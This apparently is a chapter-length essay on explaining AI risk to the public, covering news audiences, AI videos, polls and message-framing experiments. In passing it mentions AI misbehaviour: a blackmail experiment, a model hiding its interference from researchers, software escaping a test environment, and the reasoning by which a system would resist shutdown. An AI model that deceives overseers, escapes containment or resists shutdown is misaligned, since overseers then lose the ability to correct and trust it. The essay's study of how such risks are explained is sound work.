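For the first time, more people get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). These averages come from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), an annual University of Oxford survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Social and video networks took the lead mostly because television and news organisations' sites and apps have declined since 2020, by 13 and 12 percentage points respectively.

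About 27% of respondents get some news from creators who focus on news. The figure rises to 46% when it includes other creators, such as a gaming YouTuber who sometimes talks about current affairs. These audiences overlap with those of traditional media. Only 3% of respondents say that news creators meet all their news needs, and people who use creators also use more traditional media than average. But the share who say creators meet most or all of their needs varies widely by country, from 2% in the Netherlands to 34% among English-speaking internet users in Nigeria.

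The 12% who use *only* social and video networks for news, up from 6% in 2020, are a harder audience for anyone explaining AI risk. The Reuters Institute thinks many of them are withdrawing from news and see it only occasionally, while doing something else online. A clip about the blackmail experiment might be the only account of it they ever see. If the clip leaves out that the company was simulated, they are unlikely to learn that elsewhere.

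Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, based on a survey of 5,166 people in late August 2026. The table also includes the previous year's figures for under-30s, from Small's *TikTok Just Beat YouTube and Instagram as the Top News Source* (2025).

| Regularly get news there | All adults, 2026 | Ages 18–29, 2025 | Ages 18–29, 2026 | Ages 65+, 2026 |
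|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 40% | 41% | 40% | 30% |
| YouTube | 34% | 41% | 39% | 26% |
| Instagram | 23% | 40% | 43% | 8% |
| TikTok | 20% | 43% | 39% | 4% |

Small's headline was true when he wrote it, but TikTok's lead was only two points and had disappeared by the following August. Changes this small within one age group may be sampling noise, so young adults probably got news from all four platforms about equally in both years. Among people over 65, the differences between platforms are far too large to be noise, and a TikTok video will miss nearly everyone in that age group.

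These percentages also depend on what people count as getting news. The Reuters Institute puts news use of TikTok in the United States at 10%, half of Pew's figure. Its survey took place around January, about when TikTok's American business was changing owners, but I would be surprised if that explained a twofold difference.

 The wording of the questions probably matters more, since many people on the app come across news while looking for something else.

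In August 2025, 21% of US adults regularly got news from influencers, according to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*. The share was 38% among those under 30 and 8% among those 65 and over, and it was almost the same for Republicans (21%) and Democrats (22%). Of the people who got news this way, 69% said they mostly just happened to come across it, so a creator can't count on viewers having seen the previous video in a series.

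National surveys are a starting point for someone who has nothing better. Creators can usually see some facts about who watches their own videos, and those viewers may differ a good deal from the platform's average. Going by Pew's figures, about six in ten of TikTok's regular news users are women, but no platform average would have shown that the TikTok creator Janet Oganah has a following in the African diaspora.

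### What AI videos are about

*Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 analysis, covers roughly 25,000 videos about AI posted on YouTube and TikTok that year, with more than 2 billion views in total. The researchers searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos automatically. Two language models then sorted the videos by stance and topic, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They call the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because a person who posts an AI-generated panda hasn't necessarily expressed an opinion about AI.

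Adopters were ahead of resisters by about 3 to 1. Memes and visual effects made up 43% of adopters' content, advice on careers and productivity 25%, and creative tools 15%. Scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies like to talk about, made up only 1%. The largest topic among resisters was the theft of creative work (22%), followed by deepfakes and misinformation (19%). Job losses and general hatred of AI made up 13% each, existential risk 8%, and energy and data centres 6%.

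Existential risk is 8% of a quarter, or about 2% of the total, if the ratio and the topic shares are on the same basis, which isn't entirely clear. The researchers weighted the topics by views, but they describe adopting videos as "outnumbering" resisting ones 3 to 1, which sounds like a count of videos.

The 3 to 1 ratio also depends on the choice of keywords and on counting memes as support. Without the memes and effects, it falls to about 1.7 to 1. A commenter on the analysis points out that it classifies what creators made, not how viewers reacted, so a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts as adoption. The analysis is good evidence of what was on these platforms but much weaker evidence of what their users think.

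When existential risk did come up, the source was often one of the same few experts who dominate the debate elsewhere. Many of the most popular videos were clips of people like Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of well-known AI figures' views. One TikTok video warned about an Anthropic model falling into the wrong hands and illustrated the point with Ultron, the robot villain from the Marvel films. Another called AI "demonic". Viewers may well have heard that a "godfather of AI" is frightened without hearing any of his reasons.

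So a writer preparing a video for a general audience on either platform can reasonably expect viewers to have seen AI used for fun or for work, and perhaps to have heard artists complain about it, but can't safely assume they know what misalignment means. An average over 25,000 videos doesn't describe any one person's feed, though, and someone who watches one Hinton interview to the end may be shown several more.

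None of this applies to newspapers or television. Axios, CNN and The Decoder framed the AI employees' letter differently, but three headlines are too few to show how often outlets do this, or whether CNN generally stresses a slowdown and Axios competition. Finding out would take a proper sample of stories from each outlet, coded by the same rules and preferably weighted by how many people read them.

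### Concern, importance and likelihood

Polls seem to show both that the public is worried about losing control of AI and that it hardly cares. These findings can both be right because the questions measure different things.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control when pollsters ask directly, but respondents can easily agree that something is concerning. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, also surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland on which problems were important. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

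Trippenbach and colleagues describe these answers as "unprompted", but they also mention a list of problems, which is itself a prompt. A fully unprompted question asks people to name problems in their own words. Fewer people would probably name AI in response, since they would have to think of it themselves.

Search data point the same way. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Unlike poll answers, searches aren't prompted by a pollster's question. But a person can be alarmed by a headline without searching for those exact phrases.

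The foundation has a stake in these results. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise the public through harms closer to people's daily lives, and evidence that the public ignores extinction supports that argument. They also back the strategy with message tests, which are a separate kind of evidence. The 60% figure is some reassurance that they haven't reported only the results that help their case.

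In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but would be more damaging if they happened. The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, and were keener to slow AI down.

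Only 120 of the 8,000 experts invited took part. They had published at leading machine learning conferences, so they were not chosen for an interest in safety. Field's survey suggests that safety researchers would have given quite different answers.

A person can give all of these answers without contradiction. Most people would say they are concerned about a house fire, think one is unlikely this year, expect that it would be terrible, and not mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problems. A writer who sees only the 60% may assume that the audience is ready to act, while one who sees only the ranking may assume that nobody has thought about the subject, and explain at length to people who already believe AI could be dangerous that it could be.

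A creator or editor who wants to know what a particular audience thinks can ask it these questions directly. The open question about important problems has to come before the questions about concern and likelihood, because asking about loss of control puts it in people's minds. Old results also need checking, since the polls described here predate the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's post, and can't show whether the events of summer 2026 changed anyone's mind.

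### Does fragmentation create different versions of the risk?

According to a common account of AI publicity, audiences have split up, each group gets its own version of the risk, and the groups therefore end up believing different things. There is good evidence that audiences have partly split up. People of different ages get news from different platforms, and a growing minority get it only from social and video networks, but most people still use several kinds of source.

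Some evidence supports the second step too. *Memes > Doom* found that job-loss videos, particularly on TikTok, often concern manual and service work, whereas AI companies have mostly warned about office jobs. People could therefore have quite different ideas of whose job is at risk if they have heard only one of these warnings, depending on which one it was.

None of these studies recorded which AI messages a person saw and then measured what that person believed, so they don't show that the messages caused the beliefs. Suppose a poll found that people who get news on TikTok worry more about AI than people who get it on YouTube. The videos might be responsible, but the difference could exist even if both groups had watched the same ones. Women are more likely than men to get news on TikTok and less likely to get it on YouTube, and Trippenbach and colleagues found women more concerned about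 AI's negative effects than respondents in general. The difference could also arise because worried people seek out worrying creators, or because creators learn what their followers already believe and make more videos that match it.

Outlets can also frame the same story differently without a fragmented audience. Axios and CNN could have written different headlines about the employees' letter even if every American read both.

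A better test would follow the same people for several months and, with their permission, record the AI videos and articles that appear in their feeds. Researchers would ask them about their beliefs before and after an event like Coxon's resignation. They could then compare people of the same age, sex and earlier opinions whose feeds had covered the event differently. This would still leave some doubt, because a feed partly reflects what its owner has chosen to watch.

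## Choosing what to stress: extinction, present harms, jobs or rivalry

A writer who knows the full claim and something about the audience still has to decide what to put first. A ninety-second video about AI could open with human extinction, a chatbot that harmed a teenager, office workers losing their jobs, or a race between the United States and China. People who work on AI risk disagree about which of these the public should hear. Campaigners mostly want to know which opening gets people to act, but someone explaining a technical claim also has to consider whether viewers will come away with a different one.

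### Rewording a fact and stressing another

Researchers use the word "framing" in two senses. In equivalence framing, a writer puts the same fact in different words. A headline writer could report that Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs of the 2026 research-project simulation, or that it hid nothing in 9 of 20. Readers can work out either headline from the other, so if the first leaves them more worried, the wording alone must be responsible.

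Choosing whether to stress extinction, present harms, jobs or rivalry is emphasis framing, in which a writer selects which facts to present. Someone who hears that AI may take their job and someone who hears that a model hid its actions from researchers have learned different things, so it would be unsurprising and reasonable for them to worry about different things. When a test finds that the jobs message "works better" than the extinction message, the testers have compared two different points rather than two ways of making the same one.

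Roughly, these are the problems, causes and remedies that the four subjects suggest:

| What the message stresses | Problem | Cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People permanently lose control of AI | Systems pursue goals their developers did not intend | Slow or stop the most advanced development |
| Present harms | Deepfakes, biased decisions, chatbots that hurt children | Careless products and weak rules | Product regulation and liability |
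| Jobs | Unemployment, or worse work | Employers replace people with AI | Labour protections and retraining |
| Rivalry | Nobody can afford to be careful | Competition between companies or countries | An agreement to slow down together, or winning the race |

A viewer who has heard only the jobs version can't reconstruct the extinction claim from it, however well they remember it.

### The distraction argument

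According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms. If that is true, it is a reason not to stress extinction even to an audience that fully understands the risk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is connected to one side of the dispute.

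In their version, the argument starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for future systems instead of present ones.

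A further premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that it does.

Swoboda and colleagues attribute the extra investment to ChatGPT's success and add that some of it could pay for work on present harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives, and that tobacco and energy executives gained plenty of influence over policy while playing down risks. The tobacco and energy examples show that executives can be powerful without talking about extinction, but they don't rule out that such talk gives them extra power.

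Their evidence about how companies steer discussion is thinner. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The pictures had embarrassed Google in front of its customers. A company might be much slower to discuss harm to people who never use its products, such as job applicants wrongly rejected by an automated system.

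The evidence about politicians is the strongest of the four because it concerns what they did. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. But nobody knows what either would have done if extinction had never come up. They might have acted faster on bias or paid less attention to AI altogether.

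Even if all four effects were real, distraction wouldn't necessarily follow. A rule that makes companies test models before release could catch both biased systems and dangerous ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices involve a trade-off. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, makes sense for someone worried about discrimination but may do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, not that it is false.

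The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines a claim about people with a claim about institutions. Extinction headlines might make individuals worry less about present harms, and researchers can test that by showing people headlines. The headlines might also divert grants, officials' time or newspaper space from those harms, even if no reader's opinion changes. A headline experiment can't settle that, so researchers would need to compare funders, legislatures or newsrooms that gave extinction different amounts of attention but were otherwise similar. The evidence that Swoboda and colleagues collect is of a different kind.

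### Testing the effect on individuals

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract individuals. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions in advance.

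Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The first study asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The researchers then realised that answers to this question could reflect both how probable an outcome is and how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and the size of its impact if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the answers, with P values in brackets. Each P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually treat values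 below 0.05 as significant.

| Participants' judgement | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
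| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing their answers. That is a modest change, but fairly large for only five headlines.

The only sign of distraction is in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower, as the critics would predict. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category, and its estimate is slightly positive. Based on its uncorrected P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale looks unlikely for either the impact or the likelihood of present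 harms. So the headlines could have had a small distracting effect, but probably not a large one.

In Study 3, participants rated existential risks lower than immediate harms for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they saw. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" with immediate harms. This goes slightly beyond the ratings, because participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally for impact, and a person can reasonably be very concerned about an unlikely harm if it would be severe enough.

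The control group saw no headlines, so part of each effect could come from reading anything about powerful AI. Participants could also raise their rating of one risk without lowering another, whereas an editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has less room there for one about deepfakes. The experiment also provides little evidence about the opposite worry, that a public absorbed in present harms might have no patience for a warning about future ones. Some people in AI safety have this worry about campaigns that lead with jobs.

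### Making people choose

The best-known case for leading with jobs and children comes from Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, all of similar length. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Suppose the four are about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and a respondent picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Those two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons. Jobs beats the other three, and children and weapons both beat extinction, but the order of children and weapons is unknown.

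The simplest score for a message is the number of times people pick it as best, minus the number of times they pick it as worst, divided by the number of times they see it. If people see the jobs message ten times and pick it as best five times and worst once, it scores (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4. An extinction message picked as best twice and worst five times in ten views would score (2 − 5) / 10 = −0.3. In the real survey, each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for a stable ranking.

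The method's great advantage is that it makes respondents choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message very important. A poll question about a single statement also lets them agree without weighing it against other concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* mentions a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Blue Rose Research (2026), however, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown the most.

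Messages about jobs scored highest in the test. The three messages about children also did well, with similar scores. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

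These scores are relative. An extinction message with a score of −0.3 might still move people a good deal, just less than the messages it was compared with, and it would score higher against weaker ones. The test can't show that messages about existential risk "fail to mobilize", as Trippenbach and colleagues put it, because it had no control group that saw no message and gave nobody a real petition to sign. Respondents only told the researchers what they found compelling.

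The researchers' own focus groups give reason for caution about that difference. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead many people to take online courses but few to write to Congress.

Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme, and a different writer might have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which was about zero without it.

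A longer explanation may also do better than a single line, because it has room to explain why a system might escape control and not just assert that it might. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell which applicants are honest. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Self-reported change is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, partly because readers can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, but the result is compatible with the message test.

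### Whether to begin with familiar harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a campaign about familiar harms can lead to broader regulation. Reports of suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could prompt lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules would apply to a model that might one day escape control, so they could reduce the risk of extinction even if the public isn't persuaded by the extinction argument.

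*Diffusion's UK AI Compass Report* gives a similar reason for starting with what is familiar. Britons come across AI in hiring tools, credit scores and hospital appointment systems, often without calling it AI, and 74% think it will reduce the number of jobs. In the United States, 71% of adults expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A message about job losses therefore matches what most of the audience already believes. That probably makes it easier to accept, but it also means many viewers won't learn anything from it.

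The opposing view is that this strategy replaces the claim with a more popular one. Someone who joins a campaign because of job losses may be satisfied with a retraining scheme. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that pressure over chatbots could lead only to age limits, which would do nothing about loss of control. The campaign may also be dishonest if its organisers mainly fear extinction and its supporters think it is about employment.

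Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war, as the 2023 statement did, might provoke a backlash from people who find the comparison exaggerated, though its data don't clearly show one. It also suggests that the comparison might stop readers from assuming that the warning is really about something like job loss.

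A familiar harm is more useful for explaining a technical claim about an unfamiliar one when both have the same cause. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager's worst thoughts is doing something its developers didn't intend and failed to prevent. The argument about misaligned goals starts from the same problem. An AI system that replaces an accountant, however, is usually doing what its buyer wanted. Job losses are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, which is relevant to the premise about superhuman abilities, but they are weak evidence about whether people can keep AI systems under control.

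A script that started from the chatbot and reached the claim without swapping it might go like this:

> Nobody at the company told this chatbot to encourage a child in distress. Developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they can't predict everything the systems will do. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system with the same problem could become impossible to correct. Nobody has seen that happen, and other researchers think people will always be able to switch such systems off.

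The script takes about half a minute to read aloud. It keeps the conditional and mentions both the lack of a real case and the disagreement. If an editor cut everything after the second sentence, only a message about present harms would remain.

*Engagious' Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests (2026)* describes two rounds of tests in which people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious held the tests in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposed policies.

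In the first round, the script backed its warning about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified and no longer saw the warnings about future risks as scaremongering.

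Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. The company also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, since users didn't think it was making *them* dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction. The breach may well have been the main reason for the change in response, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other edits because these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment.

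A persuasive example can also lead people to believe more than it supports. Hugging Face contained the breach itself, so the incident is weak evidence that humans could permanently lose control of AI. Participants responded to the account by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*. A film can help someone picture a machine that works against its makers, but the machines in *Terminator* start a nuclear war, and nothing like that happened at Hugging Face. A writer who uses the breach needs to explain that the company contained it.

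In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies might not need to mention extinction. That doesn't help a journalist who is explaining the extinction claim, because an audience can support all six policies without understanding the claim.

### Rivalry can support opposite conclusions

Stories about rivalry have obvious heroes and villains, and they explain why companies would keep building a technology that their own leaders call dangerous, which puzzles many people. But a race can be a reason to agree on a limit or a reason to go faster. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the tools for a common limit. A viewer who hears only about the race could just as easily conclude that the other side must not win.

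Both reactions appeared in Engagious' groups. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that China would keep developing AI even if America restrained its own companies, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement, provided that the rules applied to China too.

These are impressions from a few groups in one country, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested a rivalry message. There is much less evidence about the effects of stressing rivalry than about the effects of stressing extinction or jobs. A writer who stresses rivalry should at least say what each competitor could do about the race, so that viewers don't have to supply the conclusion.

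### Fear, and something to do about it

All of these messages can frighten people, and a common rule in health communication is that fear works only if the audience also hears about a practical response. Kim Witte proposed a psychological version of this rule, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both try to reduce the danger, while those who feel threatened but helpless try to reduce their fear instead, for example by denying the risk or avoiding the subject.

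A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement can call a helpline, but a viewer has no such obvious way to respond to superintelligence. Viewers can write to a politician or sign a petition, but they may doubt that one signature would make any difference or that a government could enforce the rules. In the Engagious groups, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. "Who's regulating the regulators?" asked one woman, who believed in the threat but doubted the response.

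*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants in total, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. With an effect of that size, the typical person in the fear group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages had more effect when they included a way of dealing with the threat, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Messages without such advice also had a positive effect on average, so it is too strong to say that fear works only when advice comes with it. The analysis found no conditions under which fear backfired.

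Most of that research concerned people's own health or safety, where a person who acts gets most of the benefit. Climate change is closer to AI risk because one person's action makes almost no difference to the outcome. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Text designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, by about 12%, but was not the most effective on any other measure. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, both by less than 3%.

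The researchers also offered participants a tedious task that would pay for real trees to be planted. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less. If AI messages work the same way, a creator who judges a frightening video by its shares may be measuring the response that fear increases most, without learning much about whether viewers would make any effort afterwards.

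Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because they remind people of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people respond to such reminders by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. People might therefore notice a blunt sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this mechanism for AI.

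Researchers dispute the theory. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, then all judge an essay that criticises their country. Supporters have published many studies in which the first group judges the critic more harshly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic version in multiple laboratories and found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders replied that the project had departed from its own plan for how many participants each laboratory needed. Even if the effect is real, harsher judgment of a critic does not show that people reminded of death would reject a warning.

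The explanation doesn't fit the AI experiments very well either. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, at least during the survey. In the best-worst test, messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably also reminded people of death, yet they did better than those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also propose that runaway AI is too abstract and too far from anyone's experience, an explanation that fits the ranking better.

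In a footnote, they discuss a case that doesn't fit the death explanation well. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, showed the results of a nuclear war, and by their account it changed public opinion and policy. They think it could do so because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. If they are right, viewers could face the prospect of mass death once they could picture it, and the difficulty with AI is mostly that people can't yet picture such a disaster.

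## Shortening the claim without changing it

After choosing what to stress, a writer usually still has to make the claim easier to understand and shorter. Making it easier often means translating jargon into plain language. A good translation keeps the meaning but can add words. "Instrumental convergence," for example, becomes "a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown." Shortening the claim means leaving something out, such as the fact that the company in the blackmail experiment was simulated, and this can change the claim.

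Most research on simplification is about translation. It suggests that plain language helps people follow a claim, but may also make them overconfident in their ability to judge it.

### The easiness effect

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) found in two experiments that lay readers were more persuaded by scientific arguments that were easy to understand than by ones that were hard. After reading the easy arguments, they also trusted their own evaluation more and were less inclined to turn to an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

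Scharrer's group later repeated the test with real journalism, as Fradera (2017) explains in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. Seventy-three Germans each read four articles to advise a hypothetical friend on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two came from popular outlets such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two from publications for medical experts. Participants found both kinds credible, but after reading the popular articles they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

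Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that the sample was small, the effect was moderate and many psychology findings don't replicate. A tabloid story and a medical digest also differ in tone, detail and number of caveats, so easy wording may not have caused the effect.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) controlled its texts much better. The 43 participants were students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four short texts, two attributing climate change to human activity (methane emissions and deforestation) and two to natural causes (the sun and the earth's orbit). The easy and difficult versions made the same claim in the same plain words, but the difficult ones used technical terms and abbreviations in the supporting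 explanation.

| Average rating, 1–7 | Fits beliefs, easy | Fits beliefs, difficult | Contradicts beliefs, easy | Contradicts beliefs, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

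The researchers conclude that easiness matters only when a claim fits what people already believe. The last three rows support this, but the evidence on agreement is weaker, because the students' ratings already differed a little before they read anything. Measured as a change from those first ratings, the easy version's advantage over the difficult one was nearly the same for claims that fitted the students' beliefs (0.56 points) as for claims that didn't (0.46 points). Easy texts that fitted their beliefs barely raised agreement, while difficult ones lowered it, so part of the easiness effect may be jargon putting people off.

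If the result on expert advice applies to AI, viewers who were already worried would be the least likely to look for an expert after watching an easy-to-follow video about the blackmail experiment. The same would be true of sceptics who watch an easy-to-follow dismissal of it.

### Replications and failures

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested plain language in animated videos of about two minutes, a format much closer to how many people now hear about AI. They showed 179 non-psychology students four videos about psychological studies, with either a plain-language script or the original academic abstract. On a seven-point scale, the plain videos scored higher for comprehensibility (5.68 against 5.13) and credibility (5.16 against 4.56). Viewers of the plain videos also felt better able to evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11),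 but they were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information and were just as interested in finding out more.

Even the viewers of the plain videos rated their ability to evaluate the study below the middle of the scale, so calling them overconfident would be an exaggeration. They also found the videos easier to understand, which could justify a little more confidence.

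Some participants first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about the easiness effect, which made no detectable difference. In earlier studies, telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the effect without removing it. The earlier results are a modest reason to keep a mention of expert disagreement in a short script.

*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), the largest study here, gave four short summaries to 1,467 lay readers, about five times as many as in the 2017, 2021 and 2025 experiments combined. Easier text made no difference to how trustworthy readers found the summaries or their authors, but a more scientific style made both seem more trustworthy. In the *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, Lux, Schnep and colleagues gave 605 people a simple or a complex text about masks and COVID-19. They measured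 trust in the message, trust in science and willingness to follow the advice, and did not find the main effect they expected.

The evidence that plain language makes science more believable is therefore mixed. There is better evidence that it makes people more confident in their own judgment, but this comes mostly from small German samples, and the two large studies that found no effect don't settle the question because they measured trust. These findings are a reason not to treat "that was really clear" as proof that a viewer has understood the claim, but they are not a good argument for keeping jargon in a public explanation.

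### Jargon and the illusion of understanding

When students in the 2021 study explained their judgments of the climate claims, over a third of those who had read a difficult text said it was hard to follow. Jargon can lead people to reject a claim for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Jargon is especially risky in AI safety because even most of the machine learning experts in Field's survey did not know what "instrumental convergence" meant.

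Familiar words with a technical meaning can mislead people more than unfamiliar ones. A listener who hears "instrumental convergence" knows that they haven't understood it. But someone who hears that a model "escaped its environment" may picture a robot leaving a building, when the speaker means that software reached a network its testers meant to block. "Agent", "goal", "alignment" and "evaluation" cause similar confusion.

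People can also believe they understand something until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out how the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

A short video can easily produce the same illusion. A viewer may repeat that an AI would resist shutdown because it couldn't finish its task if it were turned off, but have no idea what would happen if its developers had trained it to accept shutdown. Newcomers to AI risk became more confident after a public talk on the subject, but that alone doesn't show how much they had learned.

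A writer also can't rely on the audience to fill in what a short version leaves out. In *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2024) had 2,041 German speakers read plain-language summaries of psychological research. Those whose summaries included extra information about community-augmented meta-analyses answered more questions about them correctly. Similarly, readers are presumably more likely to know that a company was simulated if the summary tells them.

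### "It wanted to survive" and "it lied"

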